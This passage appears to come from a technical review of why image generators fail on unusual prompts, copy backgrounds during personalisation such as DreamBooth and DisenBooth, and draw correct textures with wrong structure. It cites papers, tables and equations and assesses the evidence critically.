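| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, staged prompts | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

On the original scale, staging raised FLUX's score from 2.2 to 3.1 on Whoops-Hard and from 2.9 to 3.3 on ContraBench. On the rescaled scores, FLUX got 93.5 on simple, ordinary prompts without staging and 93.1 with it. Staging therefore closed about a third of the gap between hard and ordinary prompts on Whoops-Hard and about a quarter on ContraBench.

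GPT-4o both wrote the staged prompts and graded the images, which could have favoured the method. When Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller language model, wrote the prompts instead, FLUX scored 59.5 on Whoops-Hard and 61.2 on ContraBench. This kept most of the gain on Whoops-Hard but less than half of the gain on ContraBench, so most of the Whoops-Hard gain doesn't depend on using the same model for both jobs.

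People also preferred the staged pictures. In a study, 61 users compared pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, one by the staged method and one by another method, across 24 prompts. They chose the staged picture over plain FLUX's in 81% of comparisons for matching the prompt and 63% for visual quality. Against plain Stable Diffusion 3.0, they chose it in 70% and 72% of comparisons, respectively. With only 24 prompts, a different selection could change these percentages noticeably, regardless of the number of participants.

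The scores cover other unusual prompts as well as unusual settings. ContraBench includes "a cow grazing on a city rooftop" and "a fireplace burning inside an igloo", but most of its prompts concern an odd action, body part or material, such as "a horse with a hump". Whoops-Hard also includes a crab with four claws and a Rubik's cube with ten purple squares, which test counting.

FLUX's low score on Whoops-Hard may also be partly due to how the researchers selected the prompts. They don't explain how they measured difficulty. The averages in the table imply that FLUX scored about 87 on the other 400 prompts, only two points below Stable Diffusion 3.0, but it was 11 points behind on the hard ones. Selecting prompts on which FLUX in particular did badly would produce this pattern.

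### What staging doesn't fix

Huberman and colleagues sorted the remaining failures by cause. In 63.3% of them, GPT-4o had chosen a bad substitute, and in many of these cases, such as a man welding without a mask, correcting the substitute by hand fixed the picture. Another 3.3% came from switching prompts at the wrong step. The method is fairly insensitive to timing. Moving the switches by up to one step left the Whoops-Hard score at 62.1, and moving them by up to two steps lowered it to 58.5.

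The image model could not draw the other 33.3% even with a suitable sequence of prompts. Examples include an empty swimming pool and a compass with the wrong letters. A substitute can help only if the model can draw the object once the layout is right. The researchers also show failures on an upside-down bouquet and a six-fingered glove, which they attribute to the base model's difficulty with orientation and number.

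Models can also associate a style with certain scenes. FLUX usually produces realistic pictures, but it often produced cartoons for prompts like "a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle", sometimes even when the prompt specified a photograph. Its training images of such scenes were probably mostly cartoons. In the examples shown, staged prompts gave realistic pictures, because the early prompts described scenes that a photographer could have found.

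### When the object disappears

In the butterfly example, the model draws the object but not the requested setting. A model can also draw the setting and leave out the object, even when the setting isn't unusual. *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation*, by Tong, Zhang and colleagues, shows four pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the prompt "a dusty road with a modern car", each from different starting noise. All four have a road and no car, a failure the paper calls object omission.

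Cars belong on roads, so the object and setting don't conflict in this example. Tong and colleagues point instead to one-way associations. A train is nearly always on tracks, but tracks are often empty. The prompt "rusty tracks with an old train" produced tracks without a train, while "an old train with rusty tracks" produced both.

Word order can matter because of the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers for the image network. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder, which builds the representation of each word from that word and the ones before it, with attention weights determining how much each contributes. In the prompt that failed, the weights for "train" were 0.061 on "tracks" and 0.055 on "train" itself. In the prompt that worked, "tracks" came last, and its weights were 0.044 on "train" and 0.077 on itself.

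Their explanation is that the representation of "train" in the failed prompt contained so much of "tracks" that the image network treated the two words almost alike. The cross-attention maps are consistent with this. In the successful picture, the maps for the two words gradually settled on different regions, but in the failed one they stayed nearly identical and both ended up covering the tracks.

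The researchers say the image network doesn't cause the failure, because it draws a train well from the prompt "an old train". That alone is weak evidence, since fitting a train into a picture full of tracks is a different task. Changing the word order gives better evidence. The image network receives the prompt only through the text encoder, so when two prompts with the same words in a different order and the same starting noise lead to different pictures, the difference has to begin in the encoder. The image network may still help turn that difference into a missing train.

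One remedy fine-tunes the text encoder so that the word for the missing object gives less weight to the earlier word it depends on most. During generation, the altered encoder processes the prompt and the original encoder processes the empty prompt used in classifier-free guidance, which pushes the picture away from the old association. Human raters' average score for how well the pictures matched the prompt rose from 1.86 to 3.60 out of 5. An automatic score, which compares the prompt with a machine-written description of the picture, rose only from 75.7 to 76.4. Someone has to identify the word whose object is missing before fine-tuning can begin, and the work covers only one model, from 2022.

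### Combinations missing from the training data

Researchers who use photographs collected from the web can't control how often an object appears in each setting. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) used coloured handwritten digits instead, so that they could control how often each digit appeared in each colour. They trained diffusion models on three versions of the data. In the first, every pairing of digit and colour was equally common. In the second, every pairing occurred, but some were more common than others. In the third, some pairings never occurred, although every digit and every colour did.

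They then asked for pairings in two ways. One gives the model the digit and the colour together, as an ordinary prompt would. The other combines what the model has learned about each separately. Let $x$ be the image, $d$ the digit and $c$ the colour. If digit and colour are independent once the image is known, then

$$p(x\mid d,c)\;\propto\; p(x)\,p(d\mid x)\,p(c\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid d)\,p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}$$

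Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla\log p(x\mid d,c)=\nabla\log p(x\mid d)+\nabla\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x)$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction estimates the gradient of the noisy image's log-probability, up to a scaling factor. A program can therefore generate a cyan 4 by adding the prediction for "4" to the prediction for "cyan", subtracting the prediction with no condition, and using the result to guide the image. This works only if the model has kept the two attributes independent.

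A classifier then checked whether each generated image had the right digit and the right colour:

| Training data | Asked for together | Combined from separate guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Every pairing, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| Every pairing, some more common | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some pairings missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

Gaudi and colleagues emphasise that the models fail to keep the attributes independent even when the training data included every combination. A direct measure of the dependence was above zero in all three cases (0.16, 0.30 and 2.75), which supports this. But when all pairings were equally common, the practical effect was less than two percentage points. The failure became serious only when some pairings were more common than others or were missing.

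With an ordinary prompt, the model did far worse when pairings were missing from its training data, but uneven frequencies made no difference. The 33.14% is an average over all pairings, including those the model had seen, so it probably did even worse on the unseen ones. Photographs probably don't behave like coloured digits, so a few pictures of polar bears in deserts may not be enough for a model to learn that pairing. A digit has only a handful of possible colours, while a model trained on the web has to learn an enormous number of combinations, most of them from very few examples.

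To fix this, the researchers add a term to the training loss that penalises the difference between the model's prediction for a pair of attributes and the combination of its predictions for each attribute separately. *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them*, a workshop version of the work, describes the problem as a form of spurious correlation. The theory assumes that the attributes vary independently in the world and are linked only by how people collected the data. This assumption suits digits and colours, but not ducks and water, because real ducks spend much of their time on water.

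### A benchmark for objects and backgrounds

*Training-Free Object-Background Compositional T2I via Dynamic Spatial Guidance and Multi-Path Pruning* (Deng, Mould and colleagues, April 2026) includes a benchmark that tests more broadly whether a generator can draw both an object and a detailed scene. The researchers grouped nouns into scenes, such as a market with a vendor, fish and a basket. They paired each scene with one of 100 celebrities or 200 other subjects, and GPT-4o wrote a prompt that included both. Because they sampled the subjects instead of choosing ones that clash with the scene, some prompts will be odd and others ordinary.

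One measure, NounRecall, uses an object detector to check whether the image contains the people and things named in the prompt. FLUX scored 0.61 and Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.55. The detector's mistakes affect these scores, and a longer prompt gives the generator more things to leave out. A missing object, such as a basket, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model associates the subject with a different place.

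Deng and colleagues argue that text-to-image models have a foreground bias, meaning that they focus on the subject and neglect the background. Their user study doesn't clearly support this for FLUX. When 30 people compared pairs of pictures from different methods, plain FLUX won 72% of its comparisons on the background and 67% on the main object. FLUX could still have a foreground bias that the other methods share, but these win rates don't show one.

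Their remedy also relies on the early steps. The program first generates a background separately, then pulls the developing picture towards it:

$$z' = z + \lambda M\,(z_{\text{bg}} - z)$$

Here $z$ is the developing picture, $z_{\text{bg}}$ is the separate background, and $M$ is close to 1 where the background words get the most attention and close to 0 over the object. The strength $\lambda$ shrinks to zero during generation. The program also starts several pictures from different noise and drops the least promising ones as they develop.

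This raised NounRecall from 0.61 to 0.64 for FLUX and from 0.55 to 0.59 for Stable Diffusion XL. It also made FLUX take about three times as long per image. Some of the gain may come from choosing among several attempts, and plain FLUX didn't get the same number of attempts in the comparison.

### Cows on beaches

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) seem to contradict much of this in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. They write in the introduction that text-to-image models "have no trouble generating cows on beaches or dog houses made of sushi", to motivate their study of how well such models classify images. They don't test this claim, but cite the paper that presented Imagen, Google's text-to-image model.

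Text-to-image models probably handle many unusual prompts well. All 500 prompts in Whoops! describe something strange, yet FLUX averages about 87 on the easier 400, not far below its 93.5 on ordinary prompts. A cow on a beach is a fairly easy request, because the word "beach" specifies the layout and colours of most of the picture, which the early steps of generation determine. People also photograph real cows on beaches.

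But one good picture shows only that a model can draw a cow on a beach, while "no trouble" implies that it does so reliably. For example, FLUX could draw both the wolf and the bat at midday, but it still produced night when given the full prompt. Jaini and colleagues themselves report that the models struggled to draw a rotated or upside-down dog. It seems best to read their remark as correctly observing that generators aren't limited to copying familiar scenes, not as evidence that they follow unfamiliar prompts reliably.

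### Newer generators

Nobody seems to have published scores on Whoops-Hard or ContraBench for the image generators of 2026. The closest recent evidence is *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image-1.5, Seedream 5.0 and FLUX.2-dev. Its benchmark, CF-World, changes laws of nature instead of settings. Each of its 1,092 scenarios has three prompts. The first follows the real world, the second changes a law and describes the visible result, and the third changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result.

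All the models scored lower when the prompt changed a law, even if it described the result. The open model SANA 1.5 scored 0.82 on the ordinary prompts, 0.35 on changed-law prompts that described the result and 0.23 on those that didn't, with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL as judge. Scores for closed models such as Nano Banana Pro fell much less.

The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because a model that scores below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario gets zero on the altered versions. SANA 1.5 averaged 0.82 on the ordinary versions, so it could have scored below 0.5 in at most 36% of scenarios. Even at 36%, its average on the remaining scenarios would be only about 0.55 when the prompt described the result, so the rule can't explain most of the drop.

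Lei and colleagues also suggest that better models can be more strongly biased toward the real world. Some models that scored high on ordinary prompts, such as Qwen-Image, did relatively poorly on their Prior Resistance Rate, which is the average score on altered prompts that describe the result, divided by the square root of the average score on ordinary prompts. Improving at ordinary prompts therefore lowers the rate even if nothing else changes. For example, a model that scores 0.35 on the altered prompts has a rate of 0.40 if it scores 0.75 on the ordinary ones and 0.36 if it scores 0.95.

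Two smaller experiments involved cases more like the polar bear in the desert. In the first, the researchers removed the changed laws and asked only for concepts that rarely appear together, and scores fell for every model they tested. In the second, replacing common nouns with descriptions of the same things improved results on altered prompts. The staged prompts worked similarly, leaving out the words "wolf" and "bat" until the sky was already light.

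## How a generator absorbs the background when it learns a new object

A text-to-image model can't draw your dog from a prompt alone, because no description is detailed enough to pick out one animal. Personalisation trains the model to associate a new word with a few photographs supplied by the user, usually three to five. A prompt such as "a [V] dog on the beach" should then produce that dog on a beach. Models learn to associate polar bears with snow from a vast number of web images, but personalisation can tie a dog to the sofa in its photographs in a few minutes.

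### Two methods from 2022

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced a method called textual inversion. A text encoder starts by replacing each word with a list of numbers, its embedding. Textual inversion leaves the model unchanged and searches only for the embedding $v$ of a new word:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(v))\rVert^2$$

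Here $c(v)$ is an encoded prompt that contains the new word, such as "A photo of S*". The search starts from the embedding of an ordinary word, such as "cat", and lowers the usual diffusion loss on the photographs. It takes 5,000 steps, or about two hours.

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, changed the model's weights instead. They pick a rare string of characters that means little to the model, caption every photograph "a [V] dog", and fine-tune all the layers for about 1,000 steps, which takes around five minutes. This could make every dog the model draws look like the one in the photographs. To prevent that, the model also trains on pictures of "a dog" that it generated before fine-tuning. Written in terms of the noise, the loss is

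$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c_{\text{[V] dog}})\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_{t'}, t', c_{\text{dog}})\rVert^2$$

where $x'$ is one of the model's own earlier pictures.

When users compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion, they preferred DreamBooth's likeness of the object in 68% of cases and textual inversion's in 22%. For matching the prompt, the figures were 81% and 12%.

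### Why the sofa comes with the dog

Suppose five photographs show one dog on the same red sofa, and each has the caption "a [V] dog". The new word [V] could mean "this dog" or "this dog on a red sofa", and both meanings fit all five photographs. The tank photographs had the same fault, with a cloudy sky in place of the sofa.

The training loss favors the meaning that includes the sofa, though. It counts every pixel, and the caption doesn't mention the sofa, so the model can lower its loss by tying the sofa to the new word. In a simplified example, each picture has 100 equal areas, with the dog filling 30 and the sofa 70. Under heavy noise, the squared error in an area is 1 if the network hasn't learned what belongs there and 0.8 if it has. Learning the dog lowers the total error from 100 to 94. Learning the sofa as well lowers it to 80, so the sofa accounts for 14 points of the improvement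 and the dog for 6.

Photographs with different backgrounds make the background less useful. If the noise hides which photograph the network is working on, its best guess is the average of all the backgrounds. For $n$ unrelated backgrounds with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error of that guess is

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With five backgrounds instead of one, the error falls by only a fifth instead of disappearing, so learning the backgrounds in the dog example would lower the total by 2.8 instead of 14. This reduction is smaller than the dog's contribution but still above zero, so varied photographs should reduce background copying without eliminating it.

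### How DreamBooth fails

Ruiz and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. Sometimes the model doesn't render the requested setting properly, such as when the prompt places an object on the moon. Sometimes the object changes with the setting, as when a backpack changes colour. Sometimes the model overfits and produces images close to the original photographs, especially when the prompt asks for a similar setting.

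Only the overfitting clearly involves the background of the photographs. For the missing settings, Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the model's original training data may have contained few images of such places, or few that showed the object there. In the backpack example, the new setting changed the object's colour.

In *DisenBooth*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained DreamBooth on several photographs of a drinks can, then asked for the can "on the beach" and "on top of pink fabric". Almost all the generated pictures had a background like the one in the last training photograph. DreamBooth had therefore copied one of the several backgrounds. This is consistent with the averaging argument, which doesn't predict it in detail.

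Training on the model's own earlier pictures helps somewhat. Ruiz and colleagues compared DreamBooth with and without this step on 15 subjects and found that DreamBooth copied the original surroundings less when the step was included. A measure of variety rose from 0.371 to 0.391. The DINO score, which is named after the network that computes it and measures how similar the generated pictures are to the photographs, fell from 0.712 to 0.684. This doesn't necessarily mean the likeness got worse, because the score compares whole pictures and a copied sofa can raise it.

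That can be misleading. In Chen and colleagues' results, DreamBooth had a slightly higher DINO score than their own method (0.685 against 0.675), but users told to ignore background and pose ranked its images as worse likenesses, with an average rank of 2.20 against 1.37, where 1 is best.

### Leaving the background out of the loss

If the model learns the background because the loss counts it, then leaving those pixels out should help. Avrahami, Aberman and colleagues (2023), in *Break-A-Scene*, tested this in the hardest case, where there is only one photograph. They call the task "inherently ambiguous" because a single picture doesn't show which of its contents the user wants. A mask $M$, drawn by the user or by a segmentation program, supplies the answer. It is 1 over the chosen objects and 0 elsewhere:

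$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M\odot\epsilon - M\odot\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position, so errors outside the objects don't add to the loss. The method first learns only the embeddings of the new words, then gently fine-tunes the weights along with them. A second loss keeps each word's attention map on its own object, because the mask alone doesn't stop one word from standing for two objects.

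Avrahami and colleagues generated 5,400 pictures with each method. They scored how well each picture matched its prompt and, with the backgrounds masked out, how well the object matched the original:

| Method | Match to prompt | Match to object |
|---|---|---|
| Break-A-Scene | 0.179 | 0.705 |
| Break-A-Scene with the whole picture in the loss | 0.146 | 0.683 |
| Break-A-Scene without the first stage | 0.153 | 0.751 |
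| DreamBooth on cut-out objects | 0.151 | 0.775 |
| Textual inversion on cut-out objects | 0.200 | 0.417 |

Computing the loss over the whole picture lowered the match to the prompt by 0.033. Wooden poles from an original photograph also appeared in pictures that should have shown the Eiffel Tower or snow. This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the loss changed.

This isn't the whole explanation, however. For the DreamBooth comparison, the researchers cut out the objects and put them on random plain colours, which left no original scene to copy, but DreamBooth still followed prompts poorly. Fine-tuning so many weights on so little data seems to weaken the effect of the rest of the prompt, whatever the background. The plain backdrops may also have become part of what the new words meant, since every training picture had one. *DreamTuner* (2023) replaces the background with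 plain white before fine-tuning, which carries the same risk.

The mask also can't remove anything inside the object's outline. After training on a picture taken in daylight, Break-A-Scene sometimes drew the object in daylight even when the prompt asked for a dark cave. A dog photographed looking up with its mouth open kept that pose when the prompt asked for a closed mouth. In a single photograph, the lighting and pose are as fixed as the dog's markings, so the loss trains the model to reproduce them too.

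The method takes about 4.5 minutes per scene and works best with up to four objects. It can also learn a separate word for the background from everything outside the masks. A user can then put new objects on the same beach.

### Learning the background separately

DisenBooth keeps the background in the loss but gives the model somewhere else to store it. Each photograph $i$ gets its own embedding $f_i$, computed from the picture, while all the photographs share one embedding $f_s$ for the object. The main loss uses their sum:

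$$L_1 = \sum_i \lVert \epsilon_i-\epsilon_\theta(x_{i,t_i},t_i,f_s+f_i)\rVert^2$$

Since $f_i$ can account for the beach in one picture and the kitchen in another, $f_s$ doesn't have to. But $f_i$ might store the object too, so a second term, with a hundredth of the first term's weight, trains the model to reconstruct each picture from $f_s$ alone. A third term penalises similarity between the two embeddings. The program normally discards $f_i$ when it generates a new picture.

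Gal and colleagues had already tried something similar, with prompts of the form "A photo of S* with S1", in which the second word, S1, was specific to one photograph. They concluded that none of the extensions they tested improved on using one word.

On the 30 subjects that Ruiz and colleagues had collected, DisenBooth scored 0.330 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.319 for DreamBooth and 0.352 for Stable Diffusion without personalisation, so it recovered about a third of what DreamBooth had lost. Some of this gain may come from less overfitting, because DisenBooth trains only about 2.9 million weights, while the full image network has 865.9 million. Training more of the model does lower the score. When Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the text encoder, DreamBooth's score fell from 0.322 to 0.286. But removing DisenBooth's two extra terms left its score at 0.331.

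Two smaller experiments give more direct evidence. In the first, which used a bowl of berries, Chen and colleagues gave ten times as much weight to reconstructing the photographs from $f_s$ alone. The DINO score rose from 0.792 to 0.891 and the match to the prompt fell from 0.274 to 0.207, as you'd expect if more of the original scene had gone into the shared embedding. In the second, they added increasing amounts of one photograph's $f_i$ back during generation. The generated picture first took on some of the photograph's features, and eventually reproduced the photograph and no longer matched the prompt.

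Separating only the background from the object gives part of DisenBooth's benefit. On ten subjects, DreamBooth scored 0.321 for matching the prompt, and a version of DisenBooth that used a pixel mask to separate object from background scored 0.327. The ordinary version of DisenBooth, which can also separate pose, scored 0.336.

### Varying the photographs

The simplest remedy is to photograph the object in different places. Gal and colleagues recommend pictures with varied backgrounds or poses, while Ruiz and colleagues set no such requirement. Chen and colleagues didn't test varied backgrounds by themselves, but they did compare the methods using a single photograph, on a third of the subjects. These are the scores for matching the prompt:

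| Method | Several photographs | One photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, not personalised | 0.352 | 0.351 |
| Textual inversion | 0.318 | 0.288 |
| DreamBooth | 0.319 | 0.297 |
| DisenBooth | 0.330 | 0.321 |

The first row suggests that the smaller set of subjects wasn't harder. All three personalised methods followed prompts less well with one photograph, though DisenBooth declined the least. Several photographs differ in pose and lighting as well as background, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Comparing five photographs of a dog on one sofa with five of the same dog in different rooms would isolate it.

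DisenBooth separated a toy duck from the beach behind it using only one photograph. This is surprising because there was no second picture with a different background to show which parts belonged to the duck. The information probably came from the model's original training, since the shared prompt contains the word "toy" and the model had already learned to distinguish toys from beaches.

Recent papers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation* (2025) adds a "background attractor" to textual inversion to keep the surroundings out of the new word. It also provides separate test photographs of each subject, so that a method can't do well just by reproducing its training photographs. *Decoupled Guidance* (2026), which handles the subject and its context separately, reports that images with a closer likeness to the subject still tend to follow the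 prompt less closely.

### Models that take a reference image

Many newer systems don't train the generator on each new object. An image encoder, trained once on many subjects, converts a reference photograph into numbers that guide the generator alongside the prompt. This is much faster, and it skips the few minutes of training that cause overfitting. But the encoder still receives the whole photograph, with nothing to mark which part is the object.

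*SpotDiff* (2025) found that background and pose still get mixed into the encoded subject. When the background of a reference photograph of a corgi was changed, existing models changed the colour of the generated dog's fur. The background can therefore affect the result even when the model doesn't copy that background.

Researchers call outright copying of the reference image the "copy-paste" problem. *Squeezing Capacity from Multimodal Large Language Models for Subject-driven Generation* (2026) describes it as a common failure, particularly in systems that encode the reference with the autoencoder that compresses images for a diffusion model. Encoding the reference with a multimodal language model instead gave more varied poses. But the paper measures copying by the angle from which the subject appears, so its measure wouldn't detect a copied background object such as a sofa. *MorphSIG*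 (2026) attributes much of the copying to fine detail in the reference image, which the generator can use as a shortcut, and reduces the influence of that detail without any training.

High similarity scores can hide copying in these systems too. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) reports near-perfect identity scores for pictures that reproduce large parts of the reference. *AnyPhoto* (2026), which generates group photographs, therefore compares each face mainly with a different photograph of the same person. This comparison catches copied expressions and viewpoints, but again not backgrounds.

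The trade-off between preserving an object's likeness and following the prompt also remains. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) concludes that no model has satisfactorily resolved it. On one benchmark it cites, with 613 edits that change an object's pose or form, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed instructions well but struggled to preserve identity, while SeedEdit preserved identity well but struggled to follow instructions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the benchmark tests movement more than changes of setting.

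Background copying can also come from the training data for such systems, which consists of pairs of pictures of the same subject. If both pictures in a pair have the same background, a model can lower its loss by copying it. *OpenSubject* (2025) encountered this problem when making reference images from video frames by cutting out a subject and having an outpainting model draw new surroundings. When the cutout was the whole rectangle around a person, the strip of old background inside it was enough for the model to rebuild almost the same scene. Cutting along the person's outline reduced the problem.

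## Why generated images can have correct textures and wrong structure

A generated dog can have convincing fur and five legs. Any small part of such a picture might pass for part of a photograph, and a viewer notices the mistake only by comparing parts that are some distance apart. Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) described this pattern in image generators trained on ImageNet in *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks*. The best generator at the time produced good images of oceans, skies and landscapes, which differ from other classes more in texture than in geometry, but it often produced dogs with realistic fur and no clearly separate feet.

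### Convolution and distant parts

These generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks trained in turn. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to score real images higher than generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that score higher. The loss never compares a generated image with a particular photograph.

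Most GANs of that period used convolution. A 3-by-3 filter computes each output from one position and its eight neighbours, so information moves one position per layer. If two feet are 20 positions apart, the network needs 20 such layers at the same resolution before what it draws at one foot can depend on the other. Generators partly avoid this by starting from a very small grid and enlarging it, since a few filters can span the whole picture while it is small. But the network then has to determine the number and rough position of the feet on a grid too coarse to show them, and later layers fill in the detail from nearby values. Fur needs much less coordination, because the hairs on one leg don't depend on those on another.

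Zhang and colleagues offer the limited reach of convolution as a possible explanation. A small network may be unable to represent relations between distant parts, or training may not find weights that coordinate so many layers. They added a self-attention layer, which lets every location draw on every other location in a single step. It computes its weights much as cross-attention does, but between two locations instead of between a location and a word. If $x_i$ is the list of features at location $i$ and $\beta_{ji}$ is the weight that location $j$ gives to location $i$, the new features at location $j$ are

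$$y_j = x_j+\gamma\,v\Bigl(\sum_i\beta_{ji}\,h(x_i)\Bigr)$$

where $h$ and $v$ are learned linear maps. The number $\gamma$ starts at zero, so the network first learns from local cues and brings in distant ones gradually.

To measure the effect, they used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an ImageNet classifier computes from generated images with those it computes from real ones. Lower is better. The network without attention scored 22.96. The table shows the scores after adding either attention or an ordinary block with the same number of weights, at different resolutions inside the network:

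| Added layer | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 22.98 | 22.14 | 18.28 | 18.65 |
| Ordinary block | 42.13 | 22.40 | 27.33 | 28.82 |

Attention helped only on the larger grids, where convolution has the furthest to reach, and extra weights alone did not produce the gain.

However, a generator could lower its FID by drawing better fur, even if its animals still had the wrong number of feet. The comparison by class is more relevant. The new model was much better than the previous best one on goldfish and Saint Bernards, but had less of an advantage on valleys, stone walls and coral fungus. Zhang and colleagues had also changed the training procedure, and these changes account for about half of the overall improvement in FID over the previous model, from 27.62 to 18.65. They don't report results by class for the version with the new training procedure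 but no attention, so the comparison can't show whether attention in particular improved the structure.

### Switching trees and doors on and off

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for the parts of a generator that produce particular objects. They studied convolutional models called Progressive GANs that had been trained on photographs of scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms. The generator layer they examined most closely has 512 units, each with its own map of activity across the picture.

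A segmentation network labelled every pixel of the generated images with an object class. The researchers then compared the area $A$ where a unit's activity exceeded a threshold with the area $B$ labelled as, for example, "table", over many images:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Intersection over union measures how closely the area where a unit is active matches the area an object occupies. It is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. One unit in a generator of dining-room images scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint, so the unit can't have been matching a single texture.

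Almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects, while units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. So this type of generator represents a table as an object several layers before it produces the grain of the wood.

A unit that is active wherever there is a tree may not be what makes the tree appear. To test this, Bau and colleagues set groups of units to zero, or forced them to the average level they had where the object was present. The effect of a group $U$ on class $c$ is the difference between the amounts of $c$ in the two resulting pictures:

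$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

Here $s_c$ measures how much of class $c$ the segmentation network finds, adjusted for how common the class is. A search then found the units with the largest effect.

Switching off the generator's tree units removed trees from pictures of churches and left the buildings in place. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units per class removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. The researchers suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always includes it.

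Next they activated 20 door units at a single position in pictures of churches. When the position was on a building, a door often appeared, with a size, material and style that suited the wall. This worked especially well on bricks or where there was already a window. If there was already a door, it grew larger. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door.

Bau and colleagues followed the change through the later layers. It grew until it peaked at layer 12, but it affected the last layers less near trees and sky than near buildings. This shows where the door disappears, but they list the reason it disappears among their open questions.

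Perhaps the later layers respond to a combination of signals. Forcing 20 units on leaves the other 492 unchanged, and in the sky these still carry the signals for sky. Suppose a later unit draws door details with strength $\max(0,\,d+b-4)$, where $d$ is the door signal and $b$ is the contribution from the surroundings. If $d=3$, the strength is 1 on a wall with $b=2$ and 0 in a sky with $b=-2$. Training on photographs of churches would rarely, if ever, have required door details in the sky.

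The background can change the label a classifier assigns, and in this generator it affects whether an object appears and what it looks like. But a check on each door's immediate surroundings can't limit the total number of doors. A wall with four front doors has brick around each one, so every door could pass.

Particular units also caused some visible errors. In about ten minutes, a person could identify 20 units that were most active in pictures with obvious flaws. Switching them off lowered the FID of such pictures from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. People judged the repaired version more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons. These results do not show that each kind of structural error, such as a wrong number of legs, has its own unit.

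### Objects that a GAN leaves out

A generator can also leave out a difficult structure instead of drawing it badly. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones, using a segmentation network to measure how much of each image each type of object covered. Progressive GANs produced too few people, cars and fences when trained on churches, and too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps when trained on bedrooms.

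They summarised the differences in a single number, based on the average area $\mu$ of each class and the covariances $\Sigma$ between the areas, for generated ($g$) and training ($t$) images:

$$\text{FSD}=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_t\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

For bedrooms, this distance was 428.4 for the early model WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for the later StyleGAN, so the newer models matched the contents of real rooms much better. StyleGAN's images still had too few doors, wardrobes and people.

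A segmentation network might miss people because the generator drew them too badly to recognise. To rule this out, Bau and colleagues took photographs that contained people and searched for the closest image that the later layers of the generator could make. In the examples they show, the reconstruction left the person out and continued the scene in their place, rather than showing a distorted figure. The search may have missed a better reconstruction, but it could recover the generator's own images almost perfectly.

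GAN training probably makes such omissions easy. A malformed person helps the discriminator identify a picture as generated, whereas a church with nobody in front of it looks like many real photographs. The discriminator would have to compare many pictures to detect that people are too rare. A diffusion model's loss, however, measures the error on each training image, including those with people, so leaving people out raises the loss.

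### New images from old patches

The loss of a diffusion model presents a different puzzle. As with any squared error, the best guess is an average over everything that could have produced the noisy image, and with a finite training set, only the training images could have. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from this fact. If the training images are $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$, the best guess at the finished picture is

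$$\hat x_0=\sum_i W_i\,x^{(i)},\qquad W_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

with the weights $W_i$ adding up to 1. In words, it is an average of the training images in which the ones closest to the noisy image count most.

As the noise falls, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the squared distances to two training images are 1.0 and 1.2, the nearer image gets about 22,000 times as much weight as the other. The next step moves the picture closer to that image, which raises its weight further. A model that minimised its loss perfectly would therefore only reproduce its training set, so a diffusion model can make something new only if it doesn't reach that minimum.

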